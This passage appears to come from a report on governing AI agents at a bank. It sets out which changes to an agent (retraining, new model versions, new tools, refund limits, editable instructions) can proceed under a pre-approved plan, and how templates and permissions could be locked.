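| Change | Covered? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the fee model on recent complaints | Yes | It passes the fixed test overall and for each main customer group |
| Update the list of card fees | Yes | The agent gives the right amount in test cases for every changed fee |
| Use a new version of the same supplier's language model | Only with the three fixed choices and template letters | It passes the fixed test and a set of hostile emails before release |
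| Use a new language model to write free-form letters | No | A fixed test covers too little of what could change |
| Add a tool, such as one that closes accounts | No | The agent could cause kinds of harm that the tests don't cover |
| Raise the refund limits or check the log less often | No | A mistake could cost more or last longer |
| Let users rewrite the instructions | No, except for fields such as the greeting | One new sentence could change who gets a refund |

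The bank can name a new tool in advance, but it would also have to design the tests, limits and fallback for account closures before approving the plan. That is most of the work of an ordinary review, so doing it early makes sense only if the bank is fairly sure it will add the tool.

Instructions are the main difficulty for self-service agents, because employees use these tools to write and change the instructions themselves. A bank with thousands of agents also couldn't write a plan for each one. It could instead write one plan for a template, lock the parts that affect decisions and let employees edit the rest. Employees would have to request a review to change a locked part.

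A plan also works only for changes that someone decides to make. Imvaria chooses when to release a new version, but a supplier's update or an inherited permission can change a bank's agent without the bank deciding to change it. The bank would therefore need to keep the agent's permissions fixed and secure the right to keep using the old model until the new one passes.
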